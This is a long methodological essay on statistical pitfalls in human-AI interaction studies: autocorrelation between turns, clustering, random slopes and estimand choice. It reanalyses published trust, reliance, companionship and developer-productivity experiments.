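Shuffling is another common way to estimate what chance alone would produce. Schessl also tested the measures within each conversation separately and got 1,408 significant results, compared with an average of 540 after shuffling the labels within conversations. But as Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, shuffling destroys the labels' autocorrelation, which tends to make the shuffled correlations too weak. Chance alone could therefore produce more than 540 significant results, so the excess is probably smaller than it looks.

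With many conversations, researchers can instead pair the measure from one conversation with the labels from another, as Afyouni and colleagues did with brain data. For a single long conversation, Yuan and Shou suggest sliding one series along the other. The analyst cuts r turns from each end of one series and tries every shift of the other by up to r turns in either direction. The analyst then counts how many of these 2r + 1 alignments, including the true one, give a correlation at least as strong as the true one, and divides that count by r + 1. The result works like a p-value. With r = 19, the true alignment must give a stronger correlation than all 38 others to reach 0.05. The shifted series must keep the same statistical behaviour over time, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover running totals.

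### Findings that fail a stricter test

A correlation can fail a stricter test because it is false or because there is too little data to confirm it. If the correlation in Schessl's example really were 0.15, a test with 22 effective turns would miss it about 90% of the time. The title of Schessl's paper suggests that 42% of turn-level findings "may be spurious", and the conclusion calls them artifacts, but some of them could be real.

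The replication results suggest that many of the rejected findings were real, at least for these users. Replication required a significant correlation in the same direction. If all 30 rejected findings had been false, we would expect fewer than one to replicate by chance, but nine did. However, the 50 new conversations came from the same small group of people, so one person's quirk could also replicate.

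Findings that passed the correction replicated more often, by 27 percentage points. A simple 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 5 to 49 points, but it is too narrow because it treats 74 correlations from the same conversations as independent. Any stricter test would also favour large correlations, which are more likely to replicate anyway. To show that correcting for autocorrelation itself helps, Schessl would need to compare it with something simpler, such as a lower p-value threshold for the pooled test.

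Schessl also argued that whether a finding survives depends more on the measure's autocorrelation than on the size of its effect. Schessl's evidence was that three groups of measures with low autocorrelation lost 14% of their findings, while seven groups with higher autocorrelation lost 33%. This comparison leaves out two other groups with low autocorrelation. With them included, measures with an autocorrelation of about 0.2 or less lost 9 of 20 findings for the manipulation label, and the others lost 8 of 24. Rolling averages, with an autocorrelation of 0.91, lost none of their three.

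An autocorrelated measure can still give a sound result if its effect is large enough. In one case, smoothing a measure over recent turns raised its correlation with the label from 0.08 to 0.16 and its autocorrelation from 0.06 to 0.70. The naive confidence interval for the new correlation ran from 0.142 to 0.178. Schessl's corrected interval was more than twice as wide, from 0.118 to 0.202, but still well above zero.

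### Which question each method answers

Researchers can avoid much of the problem of dependence between turns by giving each conversation a single score. They can use these scores to study whole conversations, for example to test whether people trust a warm chatbot more than a neutral one. The scores can't show what happens from one turn to the next, and may even make an effect look like its opposite. Chatbots usually apologise after mistakes, so conversations with many apologies may have low trust scores even if each apology restores some trust.

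Scores for whole conversations can also be clustered. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) used an LLM to code each dialogue for 21 conversational strategies, and correlated each strategy with how accurately people identified fake news. Scoring whole dialogues removes the dependence between turns. But the researchers measured people at weeks 0, 2 and 4, and if the same person contributes several dialogues, those dialogues aren't independent and should be clustered by participant.

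First differences (changes from one turn to the next) show whether two measures change together. Differencing also removes each participant's usual level. In Schessl's data, differencing cut the autocorrelation of the strongest running total from 0.93 to 0.12, largely because the difference between consecutive running totals is the latest turn's score.

Schessl generally recommends analysing differences between turns rather than levels, but differencing can worsen autocorrelation in measures that weren't running totals. Under the simple carry-over model, it changes an autocorrelation of ρ to −(1 − ρ)/2. This helps a measure with ρ = 0.8, which goes to −0.1. A measure with no autocorrelation goes to −0.5 and becomes noisier, because each difference contains the random variation of two turns. Differences also can't detect a steady effect. If a chatbot is equally warm throughout, there are no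 changes in warmth to correlate with changes in trust.

A mixed-effects model with autoregressive errors keeps the data at the turn level. It includes a random intercept and a term for what carries over from the previous turn. A random intercept alone can't capture this carry-over because it treats all of a participant's turns as equally similar. Researchers can use the model to test whether trust is higher than usual in turns where the chatbot is warmer.

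The weakness is that analysts have to choose the right pattern of carry-over. Yuan and Shou cite simulations of a related technique, in which researchers model the autocorrelation and remove it before testing. False positive rates in those simulations were worryingly high. Cluster-robust standard errors protect against a wrong choice of pattern if there are enough participants.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

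Moore and colleagues had far more data than Schessl. Their logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, but only 19 users, all of whose logs showed signs of delusional thinking. In one analysis, they examined whether conversations ran longer after certain kinds of message. For each message, the outcome was the logarithm of the number of messages still to come.

The number of messages remaining in a conversation falls by one with every message, so neighbouring rows have almost identical values. Moore and colleagues accounted for this by clustering their standard errors by participant, which is the right choice when each person contributes hundreds of conversations. They found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages.

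However, one user's logs contain 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and two users account for almost half. If most of the uncertainty comes from differences between users, the data are about as informative as logs from 6.5 equally active users would be (1 divided by the sum of the squared message shares). Cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small with so few effective clusters, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. When Moore and colleagues charted how common each category of message was, they averaged the 19 participants' individual rates, which stops the heaviest user from dominating.

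Clustering can also change what a result means. Moore and colleagues report that after a user expresses romantic interest, the chatbot is 7.4 times more likely to do so within the next three messages. An increase like this could occur even if the chatbot were not responding to the user. Suppose all conversations are equally long and 10% are romantic role-play, in which half of all messages express romantic interest at random, while the rest contain no romantic messages. The chance that any given chatbot message is romantic is 5%, but after a romantic message from the user it is 50%, ten times higher. To isolate the chatbot's response, researchers would have to compare messages within the same conversation.

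### When both speakers are participants

In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026) had 78 students of German find differences between pictures by describing them, once with a classmate and once with a voice-based AI. They compared conversation length and number of turns with paired t-tests, using one value per student for each partner. For response times and other turn-level measures, they used mixed-effects models with a random intercept for each student. They plotted these measures as one average per session, which avoids counting every turn as a new observation.

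The 78 students produced only 39 conversations with classmates, though, because both speakers were participants, so the length of each of these conversations appears twice in the data. Conversations with classmates lasted 764 seconds on average, compared with 608 with the AI (p < 0.001). Double counting can inflate the test statistic by at most √2, so in the worst case a p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.02, and the difference would still be statistically significant.

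For the share of time that each student spent speaking, the dependence has the opposite effect. If one classmate talks more, the other usually talks less, so the average across a pair is always close to half. The 39 pairs therefore give a more precise estimate of that average than 78 unrelated students would, and a test that ignores the pairing overstates the uncertainty. Students spoke for 48% of the time with a classmate and 37% with the AI, and a test that accounted for the pairs would probably make this difference look even more certain. Ignoring dependence makes the evidence look weaker here, contrary to Schessl's claim that it always makes evidence look stronger.

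Scheinberg and colleagues also used a running total, but avoided problems by analysing only the final count of grammatical patterns each student picked up from the partner over a whole dialogue. After they controlled for how much language each partner supplied, the AI's advantage on this count wasn't significant (p = 0.09). The advantage was significant when they counted only patterns that the partner had used recently (p ≤ 0.001 for three definitions of "recently"). The first count covers the dialogue as a whole and the second measures short-term imitation, and neither treats successive turns as separate observations.

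In other studies, participants rate a dialogue that someone else has written. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants compared LLM and human responses over 23 turns. The researchers used a mixed-effects model to test whether the gap in quality changed as the dialogue went on, with a random intercept for each participant to account for generous and harsh raters. But if everyone rates the same responses, a weak reply in turn 12 lowers all the ratings for that turn. With more raters, the researchers could estimate the quality of those 23 turns more precisely, but they would need more dialogues to tell whether LLM responses generally get worse as conversations go on.

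## Trust and reliance experiments: repeated decisions by the same person

In a typical experiment on trust in AI, a participant answers a series of questions. After each answer, the participant sees the AI's advice and decides whether to change the answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design, with the participant as judge and the AI as advisor. Researchers can measure reliance by counting how often people adopt the advice, or measure trust by asking how much they trust it, but the two measures don't always agree.

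Repeating the task gives researchers many decisions per person at little extra cost. But some people accept nearly all advice and others hardly any, so one person's decisions form a cluster, just as one person's turns do. People may also learn something from each decision that affects the next.

### Nine ratings per person

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report an experiment from spring 2024 in which 4,927 US adults each read answers to nine search queries, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale. The text came from Google's AI Overviews and was the same for everyone. Li and Aral told one group that AI had written it and another that it had not, presenting it as an ordinary search result. Four more groups saw the AI version with an added feature: reference links, coloured highlighting of uncertain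 statements, feedback from other users, or an explanation of how the system works.

People trusted the ordinary search results 0.043 points more (standard error 0.020, p ≈ 0.03). The standard error was calculated as if all 44,343 ratings were independent, but each person gave nine ratings, and one person's ratings tend to be similar. Because each person belonged to only one group, this is the same mistake as counting 600 turns from 40 people as 600 independent observations.

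Li and Aral also checked their result with randomisation inference, which avoids the mistake. They randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times and counted how often the reshuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. Each participant's nine ratings stayed together, so the test accounted for clustering. The p-value for the difference in trust rose to 0.27.

A p-value of 0.27 corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 standard errors, whereas the original calculation gave 2.15. The correct standard error was therefore about twice the reported one, so the design effect was about 4. With nine ratings per person, this implies an ICC of around 0.35. The same calculation for other comparisons in the study gives ICCs up to about 0.5.

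Several other results held up in the check. Reference links raised trust by 0.091 points (p = 0.03), uncertainty highlighting lowered it by 0.157, and people were more willing to share ordinary search results than AI ones (p = 0.02). Li and Aral acknowledge that the trust result lost its significance but still list lower trust in AI search among their main findings. Their data support a lower willingness to share AI results, but not lower trust in them.

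The study also made comparisons within participants. People in the reference group saw some answers with valid links and others with a broken or irrelevant one, and trusted both about equally (a difference of 0.021 points, with a standard error of 0.014). Comparing people with themselves removes the stable differences between them, so this estimate from 785 people was far more precise than the comparison between people with and without references, which involved about 1,600 people and had a correct standard error of about 0.04.

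### Learning whether an advisor is reliable

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people stop relying on an AI that keeps giving bad advice. In four preregistered experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions and answered those again. In most conditions, they received the advice in a conversation of up to five minutes.

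The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. It argued for the correct answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer in this last conversation:

| Experiment and advisor | Participants | Told the correct answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
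|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied less on an advisor with a bad record. Without this feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by assigning feedback at random, and the effect of the track record again depended on feedback (p < 0.001).

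Reliance and trust diverged. In Experiment 1, participants rated the unhelpful advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% adopted its answer in the last conversation.

Nearly all the preregistered tests of the advisor's track record use only the fifth answer, so each participant contributes one observation, which avoids the problem of dependent decisions. This discards most of the data, but the first four answers would have been misleading. In Experiment 1, when the advisor disagreed with participants in the first conversation, it persuaded 80% of them in the helpful condition and 56% in the unhelpful one. Participants had not yet received feedback, so trust in the advisor's record can't explain the gap. The helpful advisor argued for true answers and the unhelpful one for false answers, which may be harder to defend.

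Experiment 2 shows how this could lead to a false conclusion. Across the first four conversations, the helpful advisor won 83% of disagreements and the unhelpful one won 53% (p < 0.001). In the fifth conversation, where both advisors argued for true answers about half the time, the rates were 90% and 89%. An analyst who pooled only the first four conversations might have concluded that people can recognise a reliable advisor without feedback. No adjustment for clustering would have revealed the mistake, because the advisor's record and the truth of its claims varied together in those conversations.

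One preregistered test in Experiment 4 did pool all the conversations. LLM advisors persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%, a difference of 7.85 standard errors across 1,319 decisions by 263 people. The model Jones and colleagues describe has random intercepts for questions but not for participants. With about five decisions per person, the design effect from participants cannot exceed about 5, so the correct standard error is at most about √5 ≈ 2.24 times the reported one. Even then, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, with p < 0.001.

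### Order effects

A change over the course of a session may have nothing to do with trust. In Experiment 1, the unhelpful advisor's success rate fell to 35% by the fourth conversation and then jumped to 61% in the fifth. The jump probably came from the choice of questions rather than from regained trust. Participants felt sure about the questions that Jones and colleagues had picked for the first four conversations (91% confidence on average) and unsure about the one for the fifth (21%). In Experiment 4, the researchers drew all five questions from the same pool of confident answers, so a question's position no longer affected how hard it was to persuade people.

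To test whether a good record builds trust, the preregistered analysis compared the first conversation with the fifth in the helpful condition. The rate for LLM advisors rose from 83% to 90%, which wasn't significant (p = 0.22). The comparison was preregistered but unfair, because about 80% of the first-conversation claims were true, compared with about half of those in the fifth. A later analysis used first conversations from the mixed condition, where true and false claims were more balanced, and found an increase from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). With all first conversations as the baseline and an adjustment for truth, the p-value was 0.10. The evidence that trust grows is therefore weak.

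The AI's behaviour can also change during a session. GPT-4.5 had all of a participant's earlier conversations in its context. Across the four experiments, LLM advisors abandoned their assigned position in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth conversations. Longer contexts may have made the model worse at following instructions. However, part of the rise came from Experiment 3, where the last conversation always required the model to defend a false answer against a confident participant.

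Order effects are most damaging when every participant sees the AI's errors in the same sequence. Suppose 40 participants each make 20 decisions, ten with a neutral chatbot followed by ten with a warm one, and warmth actually raises trust by 4 points. In the tenth decision, the chatbot makes an obvious mistake that lowers everyone's trust by 6 points for the remaining ten. The warm chatbot will then appear to reduce trust by 2 points, and recruiting more participants would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

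The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each chatbot. The apparent effect of warmth is then −2 points for people who start with the neutral chatbot and +10 for those who start with the warm one, and the average is the correct 4. The analysis should include order as a predictor, because otherwise the gap between the two groups counts as noise.

Counterbalancing works only if the mistake causes the same drop in both orders. If people forgive the warm chatbot more easily, so that its mistake causes a drop of 3 points instead of 6, the two apparent effects are −2 and +7, and their average is 2.5. Researchers who suspect such a carry-over can compare only the first ten decisions, but the study then becomes a comparison between people and loses much of its precision.

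Varying the order for each participant, as Li and Aral did, spreads these effects across all the topics. Their participants spent the most time on whichever query came first. The group with reference links spent longer than the other groups on the first three queries, but the difference shrank later. With a fixed order, the researchers could have mistaken the novelty of the task for interest in a particular topic.

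### Why random slopes matter

Now suppose the 40 participants use both chatbots in random order, still making ten decisions with each, and no mistakes disturb their trust. Warmth may still affect them differently, because some people like a warm chatbot and others find it insincere. A random intercept allows for differences in how trusting people are overall, but the model also needs a random slope for warmth to allow for differences in how they respond to it.

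Let n be the number of people, m the number of decisions each person makes (half with each chatbot), σ² the variance of one person's ratings under the same condition, and τ the standard deviation of the effect between people. Then:

variance of the average effect = τ²/n + 4σ²/(n × m)

A model with only random intercepts leaves out the first term. Differences in how people react average out only over the 40 people, but this model treats them as noise in single decisions, which would average out over all 800 rows.

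If σ² is 280, as in the first chatbot example, and τ is 10 points, the variance is 100/40 + 4 × 280/800 = 3.9, and the correct standard error is 1.97 points. The random-intercept model gives a standard error of about 1.24 points. If warmth has no effect on average, a test based on this model will be significant in about 22% of experiments.

| Standard deviation of the effect between people | False positive rate, 20 decisions each | False positive rate, 100 decisions each |
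|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 5% |
| 5 points | 10% | 27% |
| 10 points | 22% | 52% |
| 15 points | 34% | 64% |

Collecting more decisions per person makes the error worse because the second term shrinks and the omitted one doesn't.

A random slope restores the missing term. When everyone makes the same number of decisions in each condition, the analyst can get practically the same answer by running a t-test on the 40 participants' average differences between the chatbots. Standard errors clustered by participant also allow for effects that vary between people.

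The random-intercept model gives roughly the right uncertainty for the average effect on these 40 people, but its standard error is too small for the claims researchers usually want to make about people in general.

Li and Aral's within-person results suggest that effects often vary between people or topics. The standard errors for uncertainty highlighting and user feedback were about 0.04, nearly three times as large as those for valid and invalid references, although the groups were of similar size. Li and Aral clustered the standard errors by person and by query, so they would be larger if an effect differed between people or topics. In a separate test, the effect of highlighting did vary between queries.

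### How many slopes to include

Most statisticians agree that effects can vary between people, but they disagree about how much of this variation a model should include. In 2013, Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily recommended fitting the "maximal" model, which has every random intercept and slope that the design allows. The argument is that this protects against false positives, and both the simulations by Aarts and colleagues described earlier and the figures in the table above support it.

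The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly, however. With one two-level treatment, the maximal model estimates three for participants: the variance of the intercepts, the variance of the slopes and the correlation between them. With three such treatments and all their interactions, it estimates 36. If the effects can also vary between questions, it estimates another 36.

Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, argue that many datasets can't support this. The software often fails to converge, meaning it doesn't settle on a set of estimates. They found that the usual cause was an overcomplicated model rather than a poor algorithm, and that even a model that converges may be uninterpretable. They recommend checking which random effects the data can support and removing the rest.

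*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) adds a second objection. In its simulations, maximal models protected against false positives but substantially reduced power, while models selected to fit the data balanced the risk of false positives against the loss of power. The paper notes in footnotes that maximal models usually converge with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions about plausible values. But Bates and colleagues maintain that a Bayesian model can still be too complex for the data when those assumptions are weak.

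In the simplest design, including an unnecessary random slope reduces power only slightly. Suppose warmth affects everyone equally and a random-intercept model has 80% power. Testing the 40 participants' differences between conditions instead, which allows for a random slope, gives about 78%. With only eight participants whose combined data are just as precise, power falls to about 67%, because eight differences give a poor estimate of how much the differences vary. The loss of power can also be larger when a model includes many random slopes for both participants and questions.

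Leaving out a slope is safe if the effect barely varies between people. With 20 decisions each and a standard deviation of 2 points, the false positive rate is about 6%. But it is hard to tell from the data whether the variation is that small. In the same experiment, a test at the 5% level would miss a standard deviation of 5 points about half the time, and leaving out that slope doubles the false positive rate. Using a 20% level to decide whether to keep the slope would miss that variation less than a quarter of the time.

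Dropping slopes also gives analysts more freedom to choose a favourable result. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) lists what researchers do when a model won't converge, including removing slopes at random until it does and ignoring the warning. It also says that the statistical literature hasn't clearly established the link Bates and colleagues draw between convergence and complexity. If so, a failure to converge is weak evidence that people respond alike.

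For an experiment with one treatment and a few dozen participants, including that treatment's slope seems well justified, because including it does little harm and omitting it can do a lot. Bates and colleagues' objection is stronger for designs with many factors. In those designs, researchers can usually drop slopes for control variables before the slope for the effect they are testing. They can also preregister the order in which they will simplify the model. Jones and colleagues said they would simplify models that failed to converge, and disclosed, for example, that two tests in Experiment 1 left out the random intercept for questions because the data could not identify its variance.

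### Role-play dialogues

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, described in the previous section, used only random intercepts for participants. Its 38 participants each rated pairs of LLM and human replies from one half of a 23-turn negotiation. In its model, the rated quality of the LLM's replies fell by 0.029 points per turn relative to the human replies, on a five-point scale (p = 0.001), or about 0.6 points over the whole dialogue.

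Random intercepts allow for generous and harsh raters, but not for raters who dislike the LLM's style or tire of it faster than others. Modeling those differences would require random slopes for reply type, turn and their interaction. Together with the intercept, these have ten variances and correlations, which is a lot to estimate from 38 people who each saw 11 or 12 turns.

By a rough calculation, the result would lose its significance only if participants' individual trends varied with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points per turn, two and a half times the average trend. That much variation is possible but would be large, so adding the omitted slopes for participants might weaken the result without removing it.

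Differences between the replies are a bigger concern, since everyone in a session rated the same ones. When participants chose the better reply, the share preferring the LLM ranged from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19. The researchers analysed these choices as 23 percentages, one per turn, and found no significant trend (p = 0.50). This analysis, which treated the turn as its unit, gave much weaker evidence of decline than the analysis of ratings, though the two results don't strictly conflict because preferences and ratings are different measures. The researchers also had an LLM rate replies in three other scenarios, where the LLM's relative decline was 0.017 points per turn (p = 0.07).

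### Developers working with and without AI

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used repeated tasks to study a practical form of reliance. The study came from METR, which evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

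Randomising tasks was a good choice for such a small group because every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in their speed largely cancelled out. Whether a result like this applies to other developers depends on how much the effect of AI varies between people. Suppose a confidence interval of this width reflected only chance differences between tasks. If the effect also varied between developers with a standard deviation of about 20%, an interval for developers in general would run from about 2% faster to 45% slower. Adding more tasks from the same 16 people would do little to narrow that interval.

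METR (2026) then tried to repeat the experiment with newer AI tools. From August 2025, it collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, fitted random intercepts and slopes for developers. The estimated average speedup was 7%, and the largest individual speedup was 25%. Mixed-effects models pull individual estimates towards the average to reduce the influence of chance, but the largest of dozens of estimates still tends to be too high. TFD deliberately left uncertainty aside, so the analysis doesn't show how much developers really differ.

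TFD also found a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. TFD chose this threshold after some experimentation, openly favouring one that gave a larger difference. That was reasonable for exploring how far the average might understate AI's benefits, but it isn't a fair test of whether the two kinds of task differ.

METR considers the new data unreliable for measuring the benefits of AI, for reasons that no choice of slopes can fix. Developers chose which tasks to submit before randomization, and 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld some because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to join the study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. The missing tasks were likely to be those where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup was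 probably larger than its estimate.

The measurements had become harder to interpret even for the tasks that remained. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it difficult to tell how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, so comparing task times missed part of AI's effect.

Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects more of them to refuse to take part, and the study would have less power. The chatbot example illustrates the loss of power. With 40 people, 20 decisions each, an ICC of 0.3 and an effect that varies by 10 points between people, the standard error is 1.97 points when everyone uses both chatbots and about 4 when each person uses only one. The second design would need about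 160 people to match the precision of the first. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers accept working without AI. Researchers could also give developers a fixed task to do either with or without AI, which would stop them from holding tasks back.

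## Trials over days and weeks: sessions within participants

Most of the trust experiments in the previous section took place in a single sitting. A longitudinal trial brings the same people back over days or weeks, so researchers can see whether an effect grows, fades or appears only after several conversations. They can also separate a participant's usual level of suspicion from day-to-day changes in it.

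### Turns, sessions and participants

Repeated sessions add a layer of variation between the participant and the turn, because one person's answers also differ from day to day. Suppose the variance of 400 in the warm-chatbot example consists of 120 between participants, 80 between sessions and 200 between turns. With s sessions of k turns each:

variance of a participant's average = 120 + 80/s + 200/(s × k)

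Fifteen turns in one session give a variance of 213. Spreading them over five sessions of three turns reduces it to 149, because good and bad days partly cancel out.

Trials that run for weeks can produce a very large number of rows. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), reports 31,857 conversations, about 32 per person. The researchers assigned people, not conversations, to conditions. If a measure taken once per conversation had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.3, these conversations would provide as much information about the conditions as about 3,050 independent ones. More conversations with the same people could never raise that figure above 3,270 (981/0.3).

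### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reported a Google DeepMind trial of personalised chatbots. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. In the control group, the chatbot started afresh every day. In the memory group, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and in the survey group, it received a profile based on a questionnaire participants had filled in beforehand.

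For ratings collected after every session, the model was:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × condition + b₂ × session + b₃ × condition × session + the participant's own intercept and slope + noise

Here b₂ is the control group's change per session, and b₃ is how much faster or slower a personalised group changes than the control group. The participant's own slope is a random slope for session. Based on the reported variances for ratings of closeness to the chatbot, leaving out this random slope would raise the false positive rate for b₃ from 5% to roughly 20%.

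Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, and personalisation did not significantly affect its level or growth. On average, the survey group felt 0.06 points closer than the control group (95% confidence interval about −0.20 to 0.32), so a large effect is unlikely. Participants in all groups described their conversations as increasingly intimate. The groups did not differ significantly in regret about sharing information or in how many impossible suggestions they copied from an AI when listing uses for a paperclip.

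Only one preregistered difference between conditions, in how comfortable people would be asking a human expert for advice, remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which a later section covers. Akbulut and colleagues describe the survey group as 0.30 points more comfortable than the control group. However, this figure is an interaction, the effect of personalisation on comfort with asking an expert minus its effect on comfort with asking a chatbot, which was −0.07. The survey group was therefore about 0.23 points more comfortable with asking an expert than the control group was.

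Exploratory tests without that correction found more differences between the groups. The number of personal details disclosed rose faster in the memory group (p = 0.011), and this group copied 0.48 more of the plausible paperclip suggestions (p = 0.027). Both personalised groups ended the study less convinced than the control group that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose in all three groups, with no significant differences between them.

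Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation for outcomes such as closeness. Everyone in the analysis completed five sessions, so randomisation supports only the part of this conclusion about personalisation. Each day also had its own topic, so closeness may have grown because later topics were more personal, or because people were getting used to the questions. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would have to assign some people to fewer sessions.

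### Three estimands, three answers

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. "The effect of the warm chatbot on trust" is too vague for a trial with several sessions, as these invented averages show:

| Chatbot | Before the trial | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Average, sessions 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 52 |
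| Warm | 50 | 58 | 57 | 56 | 55 | 54 | 56 |

The average difference is +4 points, so the warm chatbot raised trust. The difference in slope is −2 points per session, so its advantage was shrinking. The difference at the last session, adjusted for baseline (the score before the trial), is zero, so by then it had no effect. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The average describes people's experience over the whole week, and the slope shows whether an effect is growing or fading. The last session comes closest to showing what longer use would do.

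An estimate of the difference in trust level at the last session is also less precise than an estimate of the average difference. If any two of a person's scores correlate at 0.3, estimating the adjusted difference at the last session with the same precision takes about twice as many participants.

Adjusting for baseline corrects for one group starting out more trusting by chance. The analyst subtracts the difference at the start, multiplied by how strongly starting scores predict final ones. The starting score must be measured before the treatment. If the analyst used session 1 in the table as the baseline, with a multiplier of 0.5, the adjusted difference would be 0 − 0.5 × 8 = −4, and the warm chatbot would appear to have reduced trust. The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, has this problem with emotional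 dependence, because its "initial" measurement came after the first week.

The choice of estimand also affects the conclusion in *Tailored to you*, where participants rated after each session whether they would act on the chatbot's advice. The survey group's ratings stayed lower than the control group's, by about 0.34 points in session 1, 0.24 in session 3 and 0.14 in session 5. But they rose 0.05 points per session faster (p = 0.046). Seen alone, the faster rise suggests that a personal profile makes people more receptive to advice.

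These gaps are based on the assumption that Akbulut and colleagues numbered the sessions from 1 to 5, as their average session number of 3 implies. The condition coefficient, −0.39, is then the gap at a nonexistent session 0, although they describe it as the gap at the first session. Numbering the sessions from 0 to 4 would make that description correct.

The memory group was also less willing to follow advice at the start, before its chatbot had anything to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the personalisation instructions in the prompt may be responsible. The early difference weakens their other explanation, that people resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. The memory group's slope is also harder to interpret. Its chatbot received more information every day, so a change over sessions could come from longer exposure or from stronger personalisation.

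### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot tried to befriend its users. They added a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations at five strengths, so that its replies ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (emotional or political) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

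In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, and it averaged 7.4 over the month. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. A single-session experiment would have found a gap nearly three times as large as the one that remained after a month.

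Attachment followed a different pattern. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot were sadder about the week's conversations ending, by 6 points on average. This sadness grew over the month in all conditions, but most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. A straight-line slope spreads that jump over four weeks, so attachment appears to grow steadily. Analysts can check for this by estimating a separate average for each week.

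At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and people who used relationship-avoiding ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval is narrow enough to rule out all but very small differences. This comparison doesn't show whether using either kind of chatbot for a month is better than using neither.

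To study exposure, the researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions a month later. Given the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot before the researchers shut it down, people who had talked with it for a month had twice the odds of doing so as people who had one session. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials, and they don't treat this comparison as causal. They could have avoided the problem by recruiting everyone together and randomly assigning each person to one session or twenty.

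### Heavy use is not a randomised treatment

Fang and colleagues crossed three kinds of interaction (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal and personal), giving nine cells of about 109 people each. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the revised paper, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

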